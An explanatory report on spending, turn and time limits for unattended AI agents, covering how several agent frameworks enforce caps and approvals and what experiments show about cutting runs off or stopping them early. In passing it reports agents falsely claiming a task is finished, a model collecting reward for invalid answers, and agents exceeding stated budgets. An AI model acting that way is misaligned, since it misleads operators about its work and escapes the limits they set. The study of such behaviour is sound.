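LiteLLM's counters expire after an hour by default, which might not matter in a short chat, but unattended work often lasts longer. If the hour starts with the first call, a session with a $5 cap could spend about $5 every hour, or about $60 over a 12-hour night. An operator can lengthen the period. The operator also has to require a session identifier on each call, because LiteLLM can't count calls without one. An agent that gets a new identifier also gets a new allowance.

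Docker's time limit counts the time agents spend working but not the time a user spends reading or typing, since otherwise a session could run out of time while the user was away. Its spending cap counts only models with a known price. A custom or privately hosted model adds nothing to the total unless the developer enters a price, so an agent using only unpriced models would never reach a $5 cap. Docker displays a warning when this happens.

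### When the software checks

The last response can exceed a limit because the software gets the token count only when the response arrives. In Pydantic's example, a developer sets a limit of ten output tokens and asks for a paragraph. The model writes 32 tokens before the software raises an error.

In the Claude Agent SDK, the sequence at a spending cap goes like this:

1. A response arrives, and the software adds its cost to the total.
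2. If the total has reached the cap, the software blocks new subagents and stops any that are still running in the background.
3. The run ends with an error result that includes the total cost.

The total can exceed the cap by the cost of that last response, plus whatever the running subagents spend before they stop. Suppose the cap is $1.00, the agent has spent $0.98, and its next response costs $0.10. The bill is $1.08 with no subagents, or $1.58 if ten subagents each spend another $0.05 before stopping. Anthropic advises developers to leave some headroom, and a job that uses many subagents needs more. The controls on subagents require Claude Code 2.1.217 or later.

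LiteLLM checks the recorded spending before each call and adds the call's cost afterwards. If an agent sends 20 calls at once, all of them could pass the check before LiteLLM adds any of their costs. A cap on concurrent calls would limit how far spending could exceed the budget.

For tools that can do harm, it matters more whether the software checks the limit before or after running them. Strands Agents checks just before it calls the model again. Suppose an agent has a limit of three turns and its third response requests a bank transfer. The software runs the transfer and only then stops. The history is complete, with a result for every request, but the limit doesn't prevent the last action. Pydantic AI checks its tool-call limit before running anything. If an agent has one call left and requests three at once, the software runs none of them.

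Docker Agent also checks between turns, and its time limit doesn't interrupt a tool that has already started. So it doesn't help with a command that never finishes, which is the main reason to have a time limit. A time-out on the individual tool would help, and OpenAI's SDK lets developers set one for each function the agent can call. In VS Code, the agent chooses a time-out for a terminal command. When the time-out expires, the editor by default returns the output so far and stops tracking the command, which may still be running.

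### What remains after a stop

OpenAI's SDK raises an exception when an agent exceeds its turn limit, and the run fails unless the developer's program handles it. The developer can instead supply a function that returns a final message, such as a request to narrow the question. This is less abrupt for a chat user, but the function has to collect any useful partial results itself. The developer can also keep the message out of the conversation history so that the model doesn't later read it as its own answer.

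When an agent reaches a limit, the Claude Agent SDK returns an error result with no final answer, but with the cost, the number of turns and a session identifier. A developer can use the identifier to resume the session with its full history, including the files the agent read and the actions it took. If the limit was too low, the operator pays for the remaining turns without having to repeat the earlier ones. In a batch, a program could collect the stopped sessions for someone to review later. If the developer started the agent with a one-off query, the SDK raises an exception after returning the error result, so a script that doesn't handle the exception may crash before it saves the identifier.

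When an interactive session in GitHub's Copilot CLI reaches its credit limit, the software prompts the user to adjust the limit and then continues from the same point. An unattended run ends when it reaches the limit.

Docker instead distinguishes between kinds of limit. When an agent reaches its maximum number of iterations, the software offers to continue. When it reaches its budget, the run ends and the user has to edit the configuration to allow more. Docker's reason is that someone set the budget deliberately, so answering a prompt shouldn't be enough to raise it. The stop message names the setting to change and shows how much the agent spent, for example $0.0312 of $0.0300.

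Some limits delay runs, such as Pydantic AI's limit on how many can happen at once. If a developer sets it to ten, further runs queue until one finishes. The developer can also limit the queue to, say, 100 runs, and the software raises an error if another run would exceed that. In a batch job, limiting simultaneous runs controls the rate of spending without cutting off any run, but the total cost stays the same.

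Estimating run lengths from logs also requires knowing which runs hit a limit. Strands Agents records a separate stop reason for each type of limit. Docker distinguishes a budget stop from an error and from a normal finish. When a budget runs out, LiteLLM returns error 429, the standard web code for too many requests. Many programs treat that code as temporary congestion and retry the request. The error message identifies the exhausted budget, but the calling program has to read it.

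Ending a run doesn't undo what the agent has already done. In VS Code, stopping a request leaves completed file edits and terminal commands in place. Users can restore files from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the workspace, but this doesn't reverse changes to external services. A correction may also arrive late, because VS Code can hold a new message until the agent finishes or interrupt the agent after its current tool call. The August 2026 settings reference lists waiting as the default, while the later chat guide lists interrupting. Someone watching a runaway agent would do better to press the stop button than to send a correction.

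### Defaults for dangerous calls

VS Code handles dangerous actions through approvals, not through its 25-request limit. By default, it requires a person's approval for terminal commands that delete files, kill processes, download from the web or change file permissions. The option to approve every tool automatically is off by default, and VS Code warns that turning it on disables critical security protections. Users have to turn on the sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections that the agent's commands can reach, and the filter that limits which websites its tools can visit.

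For interactive products, Anthropic suggests asking a person about tool calls that need approval. It advises developers to skip approvals only in isolated environments, such as a container, where the agent can't reach the rest of the computer. Developers can also add a check that runs before each tool call and can reject it, for example if it would transfer more than $100. The model receives the rejection and typically tries another approach or reports that it can't proceed.

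By default, the Claude Agent SDK also runs tools that change something, such as file edits and shell commands, one at a time. Tools that only read can run in parallel. This is meant to prevent conflicts between changes, but it also keeps an agent from starting several harmful commands at once.

### Longer autonomous work in 2025 and 2026

Early coding agents stopped often. By May 2025, a user of the code editor Cursor had posted its notice to the company's forum under the title *Default stop the agent after 10 tool calls*, and wanted a setting to change the number. Cursor described the agent as experimental and told users to ask it to continue if they needed more calls. A few months later, an answer republished by coderapp advised a VS Code user who disliked the interruptions to raise the limit from 25 requests to 250. Both users evidently saw the stops as an obstacle, but these posts don't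 show what most users wanted.

In late 2025, the VS Code team let users close an agent's chat while the agent kept working in the background. Autopilot followed in preview in the editor's March and early April 2026 releases. According to GitHub (2026), agents in this mode approve their own actions, retry after errors and work until the task is complete. The same releases let subagents start their own subagents. VS Code leaves this off by default and limits the nesting to five levels, but that doesn't limit how many subagents each agent can start. If every agent started three, the five levels would contain 363 subagents.

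Autopilot in Copilot CLI removes interruptions and restarts the agent's loop with an instruction to settle open questions itself and try to resolve any errors before marking the task as complete. This should help when an agent gives up too early, but an agent with an impossible task gets the same instruction. Before GitHub introduced the cap of five continuations, such an agent could keep getting that instruction indefinitely, according to vibecodehq. GitHub also lets users combine the cap with an option that grants the agent all permissions, so a run can be limited in length without any of its actions needing approval.

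Claude Code can also keep an agent working. Its /loop command repeats a prompt at intervals, and /goal keeps the agent going until a condition written by the user is true. O'Reilly's *Loop Engineering* describes how a separate small model checks that condition after every turn. VS Code has an experimental version of autopilot, off by default, in which a second model judges whether the request is complete. An independent check may catch an agent that wrongly reports it has finished, but a budget is still needed because an agent that can't meet the condition will never pass the check.

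Users can also now leave agents unattended more easily. VS Code's *Introducing the Agent Host for persistent, portable agent sessions* (August 2026) describes sessions that continue after the user closes the folder where they started. The older built-in system, the Local harness, ties each session to an editor window, so closing the window stops the agent. Microsoft has deprecated it and plans to remove it by February 2027, according to VS Code's *Choose an agent harness*. Users who move to the recommended Copilot harness can no longer stop a forgotten agent just by closing the window. The description of the 25-request setting doesn't specify which harness it covers, so anyone who depends on the setting should test it in the Copilot harness before leaving an agent to work alone.

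## Experiments with fixed limits: what is lost when a run is cut off

Researchers have run the same agents on the same tasks under different limits. These experiments are better evidence than the makers' defaults because they can show how many of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

### A randomised test of a token cap

In a randomised experiment reported in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) gave a small coding model 136 short Python functions, each containing a bug. On each turn, the model wrote a complete corrected version of the function, and the software reported how many hidden tests that version passed. The model had four runs at each function with a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two turns, and four with only a safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens.

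Without the cap, 73.5% of the 544 runs fixed the bug. With the cap, 53.5% did, and 47% ran out of tokens. The cap also cut average use from 10,088 tokens a run to 630, so the number of tokens used per successful repair fell from about 13,700 to 1,200.

The cap saved little money for each repair it lost, which the average saving doesn't show. The uncapped agent used about 9,460 more tokens per run and fixed 20 more bugs per hundred runs, so each extra repair took about 47,000 tokens. At $2 per million tokens, that is about nine cents, and few people would give up a working repair to save that much.

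A quarter of the uncapped runs reached the safety ceiling without fixing the bug, and those runs probably used most of the tokens. A cap between 1,532 and 40,000 tokens might therefore have kept most of the repairs while using a fraction of the tokens. On a second set of 18 small programs, Nabi and colleagues tried caps that allowed about one, two and four attempts, and the success rates were 63.0%, 70.8% and 82.4%.

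These percentages come from experiments on tiny functions, with feedback after every attempt. An agent that has to explore a large program before its first edit needs far more tokens before it can succeed.

### Turn limits on larger coding tasks

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested the model Kimi K3 on five real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test set. The initial limit of 60 turns stopped 112 runs, even though the median run took only 12 to 38 turns, depending on the problem. When the researchers reran them with a limit of 120 turns, 108 "completed successfully". That phrase may mean only that the agent finished, but the agent solved at least 86% of its attempts at each problem, so most of the 108 were probably correct.

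The lower limit stopped runs with sparse task descriptions more often, because the agent needed more turns to work out what to do. A product with a low turn limit may stop runs more often for people who write short requests than for people who write long ones.

Extra steps don't always help. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) ran a coding agent with limits of 25, 50, 100 and 200 steps and varied the written guidance about the code. In one condition, the agent used about 2.3 times as many tokens at 200 steps as at 25 and solved no more problems. The more elaborate guidance did worse at 50 steps, apparently because the agent ran out of steps before the recommended workflow could help. A team that adds instructions such as "run every test before finishing" should therefore recheck its step limit.

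### "Agent in a Bottle"

When one run handles a whole batch, a stop can lose the entire job. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents between 2.6 and 5.6 million items to process, far too many to send to a large model one at a time. Each agent had to find a cheaper method, such as training a small model or writing a program, and apply it to every item. The three jobs were to extract product details, such as material, from Amazon listings, to judge how well products matched shoppers' searches, and to estimate whether documents were machine-written. Ten models did each job twice, for 60 runs.

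A run could last up to ten hours and use up to five million tokens, with output tokens counting double and cached tokens counting a tenth. The agents knew these limits and could check how much was left. When a run reached either limit, the software ended it and scored the output file, filling any gaps with uninformative answers.

The token limit stopped 21 runs, eight of them before they had delivered the required file. Four of those eight were GPT-5.6 Sol runs. In one, the model's reasoning included a note about watching the budget, and the agent then launched a script that labelled thousands of samples through paid model calls. The budget ran out soon afterwards. Sol's runs cost about $12 each on average, which is a lot to spend without getting a result.

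To find out how much the limit mattered, Sonthalia and colleagues repeated all 21 stopped runs without enforcing it, but still gave the agents the same stated budget. The table shows each model's average score over two runs, before and after the new runs replaced the stopped ones. The last column compares the new average with the model's score when it answers items one at a time, which would be far too expensive for the full batch.

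| Model and job | With the limit | After the reruns | Share of one-at-a-time score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, machine-written documents | 0.713 | 0.929 | Over 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, machine-written documents | 0.500 | 0.800 | About 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, product listings | 0.184 | 0.386 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, shopping searches | 0.198 | 0.272 | About 49% |

On the document job, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Sol's original average was therefore no better than the score for an empty file. Opus 5's improvement may have come from a single run. Sonthalia and colleagues mention an Opus 5 run on this job that scored 0.925. If it was one of the original two runs, the other must have scored about 0.50.

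The reruns probably overstate the harm done by the limit. They started from the beginning, so they don't show what the stopped agents would have done next. Runs that went badly once also tend to go better the second time, even with the same limit. Repeating the 21 runs with the limit still in force would show how much of the gain was luck.

Most of the weak results had other causes. In the original experiment, 48 of the 60 runs scored clearly below the same model's one-at-a-time score, and 47 still did after the reruns. The other 39 runs ended when the agent marked its job complete. In one of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened the input file and received the first 49 lines, with a warning that the output was incomplete. It treated 49 as the total number of items, delivered 49 answers and finished with nearly 4.95 million tokens unused.

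Sonnet 5 chose a poor method for the product listings in both of its runs. It applied a small model without training it for the job, and scored 0.194 and 0.113, compared with 0.444 when it answered the listings one at a time. One of the two low-scoring runs used only a million tokens. A higher limit would not have helped in any of these cases, but software that compared the number of answers with the number of items would have caught Gemini's mistake immediately.

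### Robot agents that ran out of model calls

Si, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, compared two ways for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to control simulated robots. In the first, the agent calls tools for single actions, such as moving an arm, and generally needs another model call to respond to each result. In the second, it writes short programs that carry out several actions, check the results and retry if needed. Both versions could make 40 model calls per task, or 100 on the group of longer tasks, within two hours. Across 700 tasks, writing programs raised the success rate from 63.1% to 71.7%.

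The program-writing agent solved 96 tasks that the tool-calling agent didn't. In 52 of these, the tool-calling agent had used up its model calls, and in the other 44 it failed with calls left. The experiment changed the interface but kept the limit the same, so only reruns with a higher limit could show how many of the 52 were false stops, meaning runs that would have finished with more calls.

The comparison does show that the effect of a call limit depends heavily on what an agent can do with each call. On tasks that both agents solved, the tool-calling agent averaged 17.0 model calls and the program-writing agent 8.7, so the same limit left the program-writing agent with far more calls to spare. This difference can't be attributed to any one feature, because the interfaces also differed in which images and results they returned to the model.

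Si and colleagues also cut off their recorded runs at different token totals. On one group of tasks, the program-writing agent needed a budget of 564,000 tokens per task to match the tool-calling agent's final success rate, while the tool-calling agent needed 3.18 million. As with any replay, the figures apply only to a limit that the agent can't see.

### Whether successful runs still end sooner

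In 2024, the developers of SWE-agent, an early coding agent, found that its successful runs ended sooner than its failed runs. According to Nabi and colleagues, the developers suspected that a larger budget was unlikely to improve its performance.

The same difference appeared with GPT-6 Astra in a second experiment by Si and colleagues. In 2,100 attempts at tabletop tasks, solved attempts averaged 19.3 model calls and failed ones 32.2. The longest attempt took 76 calls, so the limit of 100 stopped none of them, although about half failed. Part of the difference arises because the simulator ends an attempt as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing agent continues until it gives up or reaches the simulator's own step limit.

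A difference in averages is also little evidence about the slow successes that a limit would remove. Hard tasks tend to take longer and fail more often, so failures can be longer on average even if continuing is worthwhile on every hard task. Newer models have produced enough late successes in cybersecurity tests to make the 2024 conclusion unreliable for those tests.

### What larger budgets add

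The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the security company Irregular gave agents hacking tasks with unusually high limits of 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released in November 2025 gained more from the larger budgets than earlier models did.

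Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. Raising the limit from 25 to 50 million tokens would therefore help about as much as raising it from one to two million, although it adds 25 times as many tokens. Runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

AISI also tested seven models on two longer simulated attacks, one on a company network and one on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign that the gains were levelling off.

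Other kinds of work respond differently. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five sets of tasks, with five runs per task in each condition. The table covers the runs in which the software told the agent whether each answer was right and let it try again. The gain is the average improvement from the usual limit, or the top of its range, to the higher limit.

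| Tasks | Usual limit, tokens | Higher limit, tokens | Gain, percentage points | Runs that used up the higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3% |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.2 | 13.2% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.9 | 5.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 15.5 | 4.2% |
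| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.5 | 0.5% |

The small gains in coding don't mean that coding agents work well on small budgets, since the usual limit on SWE-Bench Pro already allows 250 turns. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from one million to ten million tokens raised performance on the two coding sets by about 25%. Extra tokens had mostly stopped helping by the time the agents reached the usual limits. The mathematics result is less certain because it comes from only 12 tasks and varied widely between models.

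Few runs used up the higher limits, partly because McFadyen and colleagues also had a circuit breaker, which ended a run when another model judged that the agent had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. This rule stopped 31% of the runs on SWE-Bench Pro. Without it, many of those agents would probably have continued towards 30 million tokens.

The feedback also makes some gains larger than an ordinary user could expect. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain fell from 15.5 to 8.3 points when the agent didn't learn whether its answers were right. Even then, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the success rate on most of the task sets, and on HealthBench agents often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

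McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten runs that shared the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting five million tokens ten ways raised the chance of at least one correct answer from 42% to 61%. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs did better only above a threshold somewhere between 23 and 30 million total tokens, or at least 2.3 million per run. Below that threshold, one long run was better, so a low limit with automatic restarts would have solved fewer problems. The newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget.

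Irregular suggests choosing the test budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI found that, on difficult tasks, this cost falls at first as the budget grows, then rises as more of the spending goes to runs that can't recover. But the budget with the lowest cost per success can be too small for an operator who places a high value on each success. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 runs, the cost per completion is lowest at a limit of 10 turns, but the best limit was 80 when each job was worth $20 and each turn cost $0.05.

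### Applying a tested limit to a product

An operator can learn from such a sweep how the completion rate changes with the limit for one model and one kind of task. The limits researchers choose for their own tests are a poorer guide because they may serve another purpose. In one set of cyber tests, AISI caps runs at 2.5 million tokens and acknowledges that this "artificially lowers success rates". Without the cap, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the task length at which they start to fail.

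Benchmarks also leave out several drawbacks of a high limit. A correct answer usually counts as much after two hours as after two minutes, because nobody is waiting for it. The agents in these experiments worked on test programs, simulated robots and practice networks, where a mistake could do little damage. A sweep of limits may therefore favour letting an agent continue to turn 200, even when a customer would have left by turn 20 or an earlier action would have deleted real data.

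Benchmark tasks stay fixed, but users may give an agent longer jobs as they come to trust it. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take to do it. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. Tasks vary widely around this trend, which AISI has tested only in cybersecurity and software. But the trend suggests that a limit which rarely stops five-minute jobs could stop most day-long ones.

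A new model can raise or lower the right limit. McFadyen and colleagues found that on four of six task sets, newer models used fewer output tokens to solve tasks within their reach, which would allow a lower limit. The newer models also solved harder tasks, which often need a higher limit. AISI estimates that with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they reach the same success rate on tasks that take a person about 14 hours. Older models gained less from the same increase. Newer models also do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

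Weaker models can need a larger budget for the same job. Nabi and colleagues also tested a smaller model, which solved the task in 11.1% of its runs without a cap. Under the caps, all 108 of its runs ran out of tokens and none solved the task. In *CodeClash* (2025), a programming competition between models, each agent had 30 turns and $1 per round. The agents almost never reached the spending limit, but some models often used up their turns.

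Models from the same maker can respond very differently to a limit. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Terra on the same day as GPT-5.6 Sol, at a similar price per token. In the experiment by Sonthalia and colleagues, eight runs ended without the required file, and none of them were Terra's. With the limit, Terra averaged 0.405 on the product listings and Sol averaged 0.184. Without it, Sol almost closed the gap. An operator who switched from Terra to Sol and kept the five-million-token limit could therefore start losing whole batches.

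## Experiments with budget-aware agents and early stopping

A limit would do less damage if agents could plan around it, but 21 of the 60 runs in Sonthalia and colleagues' batch experiment hit a token limit that the agents knew about. To manage a budget, an agent has to predict how much of it the rest of the job will use, recognise when it can't finish, and stay within the limit. An agent can be good at one of these and bad at the others.

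### Predicting the remaining cost

*BAGEN* tested five models on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software problems from SWE-bench, and a simulated company that buys, stores and sells electronics. The researchers recorded complete runs, then replayed each one to the model that had produced it, stopping at successive turns to ask how much more budget the task would need. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible.

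Most of the ranges missed the true remaining cost. On successful software runs, it fell inside the range 44% of the time for GPT-5.2 Instant, 30% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7% for Qwen3 235B. On all four kinds of task, all five models underestimated the cost more often than they overestimated it. Models that solved more tasks weren't reliably better at judging their budgets (the correlation was about 0.35). The models answered with their reasoning turned off or set low, so they might do better with more reasoning.

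After training on the box puzzles, a small model's ranges contained the true cost 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. When tested on a different kind of task, trained models kept only 17% to 36% of their scores. A company that trains an estimator on its coding agent therefore can't assume it will work for its search agent.

### Recognising that a task can't be finished

The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their answers changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when stopping would save little of the budget.

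Recognizing impossible tasks was easier to train than predicting cost. On a test with equal numbers of feasible and impossible cases, the small model's accuracy rose from 25.5% to about 90% after training on worked examples. When trained by trial and error alone, the model learned either to call every task impossible or to collect reward for answers in an invalid format.

### Keeping to a budget and spending it well

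*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a budget and a price list. A local search cost 18 units, reading a document 22, a web search 70 and a deep-research tool 260. Some of the 304 tasks could be answered with a cheap search, others needed deep research, and ten rested on a false premise, so the correct response was to check the evidence and then decline to answer.

On the 72 tasks that a low-budget search could solve, Sonnet exceeded its budget 74% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99% of the time. GPT-5.4 spent less than either, averaging 97 units a task over the whole set, but it succeeded on only 3.9% of tasks. It therefore spent about 2,500 units per success, compared with about 860 for Sonnet. Low spending may just mean that an agent gives up early.

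The researchers then varied the budget to see whether the agents would use it. Each of the 115 tasks that needed deep research cost about 322 units in total to complete. GPT-5.4 bought deep research in none of its runs on these tasks with a budget of 202 units, in one with 370, and in three with 644. In most runs it called no tools at all. Gemini did respond to a larger budget, but on the wrong tasks. On tasks that needed only a cheap search, raising its budget from 90 to 480 units increased its use of deep research from 1.4% to 19.4%. These results come from one run per task at each budget, with invented prices, so the exact rates may not carry over to real products.

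A cap on tool calls has a related weakness. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured it in *To Call or Not to Call* by running each question with a tool, without it, and with the model free to choose. Web search often helped when a model didn't know the answer, but it worsened GPT-OSS-120B's answers to 48 of 150 questions that the model already answered well.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 on this set of questions without searching. When it could choose whether to search, it searched for 32% of them and still scored 0.85. Someone who knew in advance which searches would help would have searched for 39% and scored 0.94. GPT-5.5 searched about the right number of times, but for the wrong questions. Part of the gap between 0.85 and 0.94 is luck, because answers vary and the ideal score takes the better of two for each question.

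If a batch shares a fixed number of searches, they go to the items that request them first, even if others would benefit more. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier on the models' internal states to predict which questions needed a tool call. With searches allowed on 40% of the questions, this raised the scores of five of the six open models and left the sixth unchanged. On hard arithmetic with a calculator, however, one model's score fell from 0.51 to 0.43. They also found that models frequently exceeded explicit call budgets, so a budget written into the prompt doesn't reliably limit calls.

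Some evidence suggests that showing agents their remaining budget helps. In Google's 2025 paper *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Tengxiao Liu and colleagues found that allowing web-search agents more tool calls didn't by itself improve their results. The agents made better use of the extra calls when a tracker kept showing them how many were left. The tracker may have worked better than EcoAgent-Bench's stated budgets because it updated throughout the run, but the tasks and models also differed.

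### Stopping when the model declares a task impossible

The simplest early-stopping rule in *BAGEN* ends a run the first time the model predicts that the task is impossible. Across the five models, this saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A false alarm is a prediction of "impossible" in a run that later succeeded.

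| Task | Failed runs stopped | False alarms, out of all predictions | Tokens saved in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box puzzles | 29 of 62 | 6 of 400 | 27.9% |
| Search questions | 0 of 37 | 1 of 102 | 0% |
| Software problems | 8 of 20 | 0 of 512 | 45.2% |
| Simulated company | 64 of 64 | 69 of 1,280 | 74.3% |
| All four | 101 of 183 | 76 of 2,294 | 49.6% |

Sonnet's rule missed 82 of the 183 failed runs, or 45%. Its false-alarm rate was only 3.3%, but that is a share of predictions rather than runs, and the total appears to include predictions made during failed runs, where a false alarm is impossible. Half of the cases in the simulated company were failures by design, so the 5.4% rate there would be about 11% if only predictions from successful runs were counted. How many successful runs the rule stops matters more to an operator. If the reported losses cover all four tasks, the rule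 stopped between 3% and 7% of Sonnet's successful runs.

The simulated company also makes the rule look better at catching failures. The researchers created its failed cases by taking completed runs and setting cash targets or budgets that those runs hadn't met. Sonnet flagged every one of these failed cases at some point, but some of the targets were probably out of reach from the start. On the other three tasks, Sonnet caught only 37 of 119 failed runs.

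The software results are the most encouraging for coding agents, since none of the five models raised a false alarm there. But only 44 of Sonnet's software runs succeeded, and the researchers tested only a sample of the turns. Even if they had tested every turn, no false stops in 44 successful runs would be compatible with a true rate as high as 6.6%.

The savings also leave out the tokens used by asking, since each question makes the model reread the run's history. In the earlier token example, a 50-turn run reads 2.7 million tokens, and asking after every turn would roughly double that before any caching discount. Asking only after turns 10, 20, 30 and 40 would add about 220,000 tokens, or 8%.

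The value of such a rule depends on what happens after the alarm. The invented batch has 1,000 runs, a limit of 80 turns, 920 successes worth $20 each and turns that cost $0.05. A detector that stops 44 of the 80 hopeless runs at turn 20, along with 5% of the successful ones, would save about $130 but lose $920 worth of jobs that would have succeeded. If a person instead decides at each alarm whether to continue, at $0.50 per decision, the 90 alarms cost $45 and the good runs can go on. A detector with these error rates is useful for deciding when to ask for help, but it shouldn't end cheap runs on its own.

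### How false stops add up over repeated checks

A detector usually checks a run more than once, and a successful run has to pass every check. Suppose each check wrongly stops 5% of the successful runs that reach it. If the errors are independent, the share that survives four checks is

0.95⁴ = 81.5%

so the detector loses 18.5% of the successful runs. The errors may also overlap. If all four checks would stop the same runs, the loss stays at 5%, and if each would stop a different 5%, it reaches 20%. The error rate of a single check therefore doesn't tell an operator how many successful runs the whole series will stop.

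Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, deal with this by setting one target for the whole run's recall, which is the share of successful runs that survive every check. If the target is 95%, the checks together may stop up to 5% of successful runs.

Ruan and colleagues' detector reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. After each of the first six turns, a simple statistical formula converts the activations into a failure score, and the software stops the run if the score exceeds that turn's threshold. To choose the thresholds, they tried 46,656 ways of dividing the allowance among the six checks. They simulated each division on recorded runs and counted how many successful runs passed all six checks, which accounts for any overlap between the errors. From the divisions that beat the target by at least two percentage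 points, they picked the one that saved the most tokens, then tested it on different tasks.

With four independent checks and an equal split, each check would have to let 98.7% of successful runs continue to keep 95% overall. The 5% allowance for stopping successful runs can also be divided unevenly. If failing runs are hard to recognise before turn 3, the system can leave the first two checks off and use most of the allowance later. Ruan and colleagues also tried equal strictness at every check, which saved nothing at the 95% target.

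The experiments tested three small open models on TextCraft, a text game about crafting items, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The figures show the share of all generated tokens that was saved.

| Task and model | Best single check, 95% target | Shared allowance, 95% target | Shared allowance, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.8% | 45.0% | 60.2% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 10.7% | 17.2% | 34.7% |
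| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 14.3% | 26.8% | 47.3% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.0% | 20.6% | 35.9% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 1.1% | 13.6% | 24.7% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.8% | 41.5% | 54.9% |

Average recall in the tests stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its target. But meeting a 90% target means losing about a tenth of the successes. Suppose half of 100 runs would succeed, each success is worth $20, and early stopping saves 60% of the cost. Losing five successes costs $100, so the saving covers the loss only if an average run costs more than about $1.67. For cheaper runs, an operator would want a higher recall target or no early stopping.

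Verifying a strict target takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the detector lets at least 95% of successful runs finish, an operator needs 59 fresh successful runs with no false stops, or 93 with one. A 99% target takes 299 successful runs with no false stops. If the kind of work changes, the guarantee no longer holds, and Ruan and colleagues advise refitting the whole detector on new labelled runs.

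### Signals available through an API

Most developers reach a commercial model through an API, which returns the model's output but not its activations. Ruan and colleagues also built a detector from visible signs, including error messages, response length and the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Not every provider returns those probabilities. The detector did barely better than chance in the first turn and became useful only around the third or fourth. At the 95% target, it saved 9.9% of tokens for Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, compared with 41.6% for activations alone. The gap was smaller for Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, at 24.8% and 42.2%. The detector was designed to use little compute, so a more elaborate one might do better.

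An agent that keeps revising an answer can also be stopped when successive drafts differ little in meaning. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026), one agent wrote answers and another criticised them for up to six rounds. After each round, a small local program converted the draft into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured its distance from the previous draft. The loop stopped after two consecutive distances below 0.06.

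One question was whether cypress and Ajuga are both genera, the biological groups above species. The first draft had 16 words and the fourth had 162. The distance between successive drafts fell from 0.144 to 0.027 to 0.007, so the program stopped after the fourth round and skipped the remaining third.

Over 60 test questions, the rule used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds, with almost the same quality score. But stopping after three rounds saved 53%, also with no measurable loss. Stopping after the first draft saved 86% and gave the highest average score of any practical rule. The questions had short answers, which left little to revise, and a small model did both the writing and the scoring. Long reports might benefit more from revision. Still, a developer should compare any more complex stopping rule with a lower fixed limit before building it.

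Shrivastava also tried a version that scored each draft and stopped when the score no longer rose. It stopped sooner, but scoring the drafts raised total token use to 2.3 times that of running all six rounds. Neither version distinguishes a settled answer from a correct one, since an agent can repeat the same mistake in every draft.

*AgentLoop* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks what the agent still has to do to answer the request. Suppose a user asks for a hotel's price, distance from the station and cancellation terms. If the agent hasn't found the cancellation terms, it should keep searching. If it has found all three but left one out of its draft, it should rewrite the answer without searching again. If the draft covers everything and the evidence supports it, the run should end. AgentLoop uses a separate model call to decide which of these applies.

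This cut token costs by up to 88% and tool calls by up to 77% across several models and test sets, so an ordinary user should expect smaller reductions. On one test set, two existing toolkits, AutoGen and LangGraph, made similar numbers of model calls per task, so a turn limit would treat them alike, even though 50% of AutoGen's calls added little of use, compared with 16% of LangGraph's.

The method of detecting loops that takes the least compute is counting repeated tool calls. The software records each tool's name, inputs and result, and flags any combination that appears, say, five times in a row. This needs no extra model call and catches an agent that keeps running the same failing command, but misses one that changes a word of its search each time. It can also stop an agent that is working properly, such as one that checks a long job every minute and gets the same reply. Developers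 can exempt such tools or require a pause between checks. Zheng and colleagues treat repetition as one sign among several, and don't forbid an agent from using a tool again.

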